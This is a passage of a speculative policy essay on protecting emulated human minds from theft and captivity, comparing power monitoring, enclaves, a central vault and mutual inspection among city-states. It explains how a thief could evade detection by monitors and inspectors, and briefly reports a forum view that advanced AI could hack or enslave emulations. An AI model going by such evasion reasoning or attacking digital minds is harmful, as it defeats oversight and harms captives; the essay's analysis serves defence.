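Inspectors can't visit a machine they don't know exists, but running a mind takes electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. Chomanski suggests in a footnote that protection agencies might find secret emulation laboratories by monitoring energy use. He adds that making emulations would presumably require a lot of resources and staff, which would make it hard to keep secret. That may be true of a laboratory that scans brains, but a thief who already has the file needs only computers and power.

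The power an emulation needs depends on hardware that nobody has built. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Hanson expects an emulation running at the same speed to use much less if its hardware is reversible, meaning it recovers most of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat. The table compares hardware that uses as much power as the brain with hardware that uses a hundredth as much, on the assumption that power rises in proportion to speed.

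| Captives | Power at the brain's efficiency | Power at a hundredth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at 1,000 times human speed | 20 megawatts | 200 kilowatts |
| 1,000 at human speed | 20 kilowatts | 200 watts |
| One at 1,000 times human speed | 20 kilowatts | 200 watts |
| One at human speed | 20 watts | 0.2 watts |

Twenty megawatts would supply roughly 16,000 American homes, and an electricity company would notice if someone suddenly started using that much. Two hundred watts is about what a desktop computer uses. So power monitoring might catch a slave factory but would have little chance of catching a jealous former husband with one captive.

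The thief can also make himself less conspicuous by running the captives slowly, which draws less power. On the efficient hardware, giving 1,000 captives ten years of experience at a thousand times human speed takes 200 kilowatts for less than four days. At human speed it takes only 200 watts, but he has to avoid discovery for ten years. The total energy is about 17.5 megawatt-hours in both cases. Reversible circuits lose less energy per operation when they run slowly, so the slow captives might use less than that.

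A dishonest company could hide captives among its lawful workers, because a building's power use doesn't show whether the minds inside agreed to be there. If the company already used 100 megawatts, another 200 kilowatts would raise its bill by 0.2%, an increase easily hidden by week-to-week changes in temperature.

Hanson expects cooling pipes to fill about half the volume of emulation cities, so a hidden machine there would probably have to use pipes that somebody else maintains. Outside the cities, a thief would need his own power and cooling, and a thermal camera might detect the heat, though he could bury the machine or cool it with a river. A stolen file uses no power if he doesn't run it. At Hanson's figure of 125 terabytes, a mind fits on a handful of today's largest hard drives, which a thief could keep in a drawer until inspectors stopped looking.

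A central authority might do better by tracking computers from the factory onward. Hanson expects equipment to become less durable when the economy grows so fast, so a thief with unregistered hardware would have to keep replacing it. But if the world had enough hardware for a billion emulations, losing track of even 0.1% of it would leave room for a million captives.

### The case for enclaves

If nobody can find every hidden machine, emulations have more reason to prevent the theft itself. In a passage Chomanski quotes, Sandberg suggested that emulated people should have strict privacy and should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. An enclave extends this idea from one person to a community. Its members own the building, machines and power supply, employ their own guards, and keep strangers out.

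Members of a small enclave need to trust fewer people. Someone who rents a machine in a large city has to trust the machine's owner, his technicians, the inspectors and whoever can give the inspectors orders. In an enclave of 100, she might know everyone who could copy her. If the enclave's defences fail, the thief gets at most 100 minds, while a thief who corrupts a world authority might get them all.

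Chomanski argues more generally for having many protectors. He points out that an emulation becomes less vulnerable as more independent people can provide what she needs. He proposes that emulations with an income should buy security from competing agencies and switch if they are unhappy. They might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would have to compete for their taxes. Each agency would have a reason to check how its rivals treated their customers, because it might win over any who were kept in poor conditions.

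He calls these solutions "merely schematic", and mind theft exposes a gap in them. Competition restrains bad protectors because their customers can leave. But when an emulation moves to a new host, the old one may keep a copy of her who can't leave or pay anyone to look for her. If her clan suspected that the copy existed, it could offer a reward for finding her.

Competition might not last, either. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that when protection agencies compete in one territory, customers tend to move to the strongest, until one agency or a federation of them dominates. Enclaves avoid this because each protects a separate territory, but they would be tempting targets for larger states. Bostrom and Shulman note that killing a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacked or replaced a population of digital minds could leave the hardware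 intact and take over the production.

### What isolation costs

Enclaves would have to do without much of what makes cities productive. Emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if signals arrive before anyone notices a delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300,000 km a second, so

shortest delay that an emulation feels = her speed × 2 × distance ÷ speed of light

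If an emulation runs at a thousand times human speed and talks to a colleague 15 km away, the round-trip signal delay feels to her like 1,000 × 30 km ÷ 300,000 km/s, or a tenth of a second, which is about human reaction time. This matches Hanson's limit of 15 km. If her enclave is 1,500 km from the city, she waits at least ten seconds for every reply. An emulation one speed level higher, at eight times her speed, has to be within about 2 km of the people she meets to keep the delay to a tenth of a second.

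Hanson concludes that most emulations will live in a few big city-states. Communication delays would not be a problem for emulations running at human speed, because they would wait only a hundredth of a second for a reply from 1,500 km away. Remote enclaves might therefore suit slow retirees. They might also suit people who work alone. Hanson expects the very fastest emulations to often live at the edges of cities.

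An enclave could also be a fortified block inside a city. If everyone has to be within 15 km of everyone else, the city can fill a circle of about 177 square kilometres, enough to give each of 1,000 enclaves a square about 420 metres wide. But the enclave would then depend on the city for cooling and power. Hanson also expects city buildings to be joined together to resist the wind. A city government could turn off the cooling to force the residents to stop running until they let an inspector in, but it couldn't steal them that way.

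Enclaves would also lose trade by refusing inspections. In the earlier example, a specialist's training cost 2 million and added 2 an hour to her price. An enclave that trained its own specialist and needed only 100,000 hours, a tenth of what the clan sold, would have to charge its members 20 an hour for the training alone. Importing a trained copy would be much cheaper. But her clan would have to hand over a file worth millions without being able to check how the enclave used it, so a sensible clan would refuse, or accept only if she worked from outside the enclave.

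Common workers could hardly afford any of this. Someone who earns 1.1 times her running cost can lose at most 9% of her earnings and still pay for her hardware. One guard for every ten residents would use up that margin. A specialist who earned four times her running cost could lose up to three-quarters of her income. Enclaves would therefore mainly protect the rich, unless their members agreed to run more slowly.

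### Thieves behind the same walls

The rule that protects enclaves from thieves also stops the police from entering an enclave that thieves run. From outside, a building full of captives looks the same as one full of residents who value their privacy. If thieves ran only ten of the 1,000 enclaves, those ten could still hold copies of people stolen from all the others. The number of captives would depend on how much hardware the thieves owned, not on how rare thieves were.

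An enclave's own members might need rescuing too. Its founders may have joined freely, but copies made later have never lived anywhere else, and the leaders control what they see of the outside world. A right to outside contact would help them only if someone could enforce it. Other enclaves could try to do so by refusing to trade with any enclave that didn't let its members speak to outsiders. But its leaders could choose which members spoke, or restart one of them until she said what they wanted.

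An enclave could reassure its neighbours by admitting a police spur who reports only whether she found captives. It would then no longer strictly be an enclave, though it might still keep most of its secrets.

### One vault or a thousand enclaves?

Suppose 1,000 unrelated minds can either live in one vault or spread out over 1,000 enclaves. Thieves, guards and keepers all run at the same speed. The vault has better defences, so its chance of a breach is 0.1% each subjective year, compared with 1% for each enclave. These figures are invented.

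The vault usually loses no minds in a year, but about once in a thousand years it loses all 1,000, for an average of one a year. The enclaves lose about ten a year, one at a time. Counting only thefts, the vault is about ten times safer. But if there is also a 0.9% chance each year that its keeper abuses his access to everyone, the vault's total risk rises to about 1%, which cancels its advantage.

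| Arrangement | Average loss per year | How the losses come |
|---|---|---|
| Vault with an honest keeper | 1 | All 1,000 about once in 1,000 years |
| Vault with a 0.9% chance of abuse | 10 | All 1,000 about once a century |
| Enclaves that fail independently | 10 | About ten separate thefts every year |
| Enclaves with a 0.5% chance of a shared flaw | 15 | About ten in most years, and all 1,000 about once in 200 years |

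The last row shows what happens if the enclaves all buy the same chips or software. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks might favour "one-to-many assaults", which exploit a weakness that many targets share, and that rare large events could cause much of the expected damage. Independent ownership doesn't prevent such attacks unless the owners also use different defences.

Even if every abuse came to light, the residents would need about 330 years without one to be 95% confident that their keeper's annual rate of abuse was below 0.9%. That is longer than the 300-year career used earlier to estimate an emulation's lifetime risk. A keeper who copied people secretly would also have a clean record, so 330 years without a known abuse might only mean that he had avoided detection.

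When the averages are equal, as in the second and third rows, each resident faces the same risk, but losing everyone at once does more damage. Suppose three people each hold one part of a key. If they live in separate enclaves, the chance that thieves get all three parts in the same year is 0.01³, or one in a million. If they live in the vault, a single breach exposes all three parts, so the chance is one in a thousand even if the keeper is honest.

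The length of captivity also matters. Suppose it takes ten years to find and free the captives of an ordinary thief, but 100 years to free those of a corrupt keeper who also controls the police. The enclaves' ten thefts a year then cause 100 years of captivity, while outside thieves who break into the vault cause ten. The vault leads to less captivity overall only if the chance of abuse by the keeper is below 0.09%, a tenth of the earlier limit. If ordinary thieves can also hold captives for 100 years by hiding in their own enclaves, the limit rises to 0.99%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether people could still find stolen copies in a world of enclaves.

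The comparison changes if many of the minds belong to the same clan and share its training and secrets, as they would in Hanson's scenario. If a clan has one member in each of 70 enclaves, and each enclave has a 1% chance of a breach each year, there is about a 50% chance each year that thieves steal at least one member, which is enough to take the training. The clan would be far safer in the vault, even with the dishonest keeper. Spreading out protects people who are different from each other, but it gives thieves more chances to steal what a clan's members share. Each clan could live in its own enclave, but its members would then have to work with outsiders remotely.

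### If computers can't be secured

These breach rates depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. That question is also central to Eckersley and Sandberg's paper on what might make brain emulation catastrophically dangerous and which policies might make it safer. They didn't compare a central authority with enclaves.

Their clearest conclusion is that emulation is safer if computing time is hard to steal. A rented or stolen processor can run an emulated worker, soldier or captive, so someone who could take over other people's computers could quickly acquire a large population of emulations.

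Their advice on openness also depends on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, the paper concludes that making the technology open would make it safer, but if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", openness may be more dangerous. The same reasoning might apply to theft. If flaws can be repaired, publishing the technology lets more people find and fix them, and prevents a single company from controlling the only working emulator. But if the flaws are endless, publication mostly shows thieves how to run what they steal. Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software. This advice applies to the emulation technology and doesn't require anyone to publish a person's mind.

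They also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. A thief could then run fewer copies, and courts and guards would have longer to learn from the early cases. They suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer too, since the first emulations would be more numerous, but they call this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. With such early scanning, a thief also couldn't do much to rewrite the minds he stole.

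One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on the forum of the Orion's Arm science-fiction project. A participant there argues that if highly capable artificial intelligence arrives before emulations, it would probably find them relatively easy to hack or enslave. This is an opinion from a hobby forum, but it matters because defences designed against human-like burglars might fail against an attacker that is better at finding flaws.

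It may seem obvious that insecure computers favour a strong central authority. In the vault example, they do so only because the gap between the two breach rates widens. The residents can tolerate a chance of abuse by their keeper up to

enclave's chance of a breach − vault's chance of a breach

If attacks become ten times as likely to succeed everywhere, the vault's risk rises to 1% and each enclave's to 10%, so the tolerable chance of abuse is the difference, 9%. If attacks become ten times less likely to succeed, the risks fall to 0.01% and 0.1%, and the tolerable chance of abuse falls to 0.09%. Better security therefore weakens the case for giving anyone power over everybody's hardware. If attacks always succeed, the vault is as certain to fail as the enclaves, and the inspectors' access gives attackers another way in.

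### A few city-states that inspect each other

Central control makes most sense if small communities can't defend themselves, the same clans live everywhere, and outsiders can check what the authority does. Enclaves make most sense if good defences are cheap, members differ from each other and rarely need to meet strangers, and rulers are more dangerous than thieves. Hanson's scenario suits enclaves poorly because its workers are poor, its clans are few and its cities are dense, but it also lacks a trustworthy world authority.

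A middle option, which nobody has proposed as a defence against mind theft, combines Hanson's forecast that most emulations will live in a few big city-states with Shulman's joint inspection teams. Each city would guard its own hardware and police its own residents but admit inspectors from the others. The inspectors would live inside the city they were checking, so distance wouldn't slow their work, and their reports would be so short that a delay in sending them home wouldn't matter. Someone would also have to search the land between the cities, which the teams could do together.

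Suppose ten cities hold 100 minds each. Each city has a 0.2% yearly chance of a breach and a 0.9% yearly chance that its rulers try to copy their residents. If foreign inspectors stop nine out of ten attempts, each city's total risk is about 0.29% a year. The world then loses an average of about three minds a year, in groups of 100 roughly 34 years apart. That is worse than the vault with an honest keeper, but better than the enclaves. If the inspectors stop no attempts, the average loss is 11 minds a year, slightly worse than the enclaves. The arrangement therefore depends on the inspectors much as the vault depends on its keeper, but a ruler has to deceive or bribe several groups who would benefit from exposing him.

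If ten cities all inspect each other, they need 90 teams, nine for each city. A thousand enclaves would need 999,000. But with only two cities, a single secret agreement between their rulers would be enough to end honest inspection. Even with ten cities, some teams might not be independent of each other, because the same successful clans could staff all of them. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate city politics, so each team would need members from clans that weren't allies at the time.

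Bostrom and Shulman also require that several groups in society jointly supervise any automated security force, to prevent coups. To help rivals trust a treaty bot, an artificial mind built to enforce a treaty, they suggest that the less skilled party should design it and the more skilled party should inspect it. The designer would then be less able to hide something that the inspector couldn't find. The cities could do the same with the program that protects their inspection teams, if the less skilled city could write one good enough to use.

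Such a balance might not last. A city that grew a little faster than the others could become several times larger within a year, and might then expel the foreign inspectors without fearing the consequences. Or the system might work so well that the cities merge their teams under one command to save money. That would create a central authority, and the inspectors would no longer have rivals to watch them.
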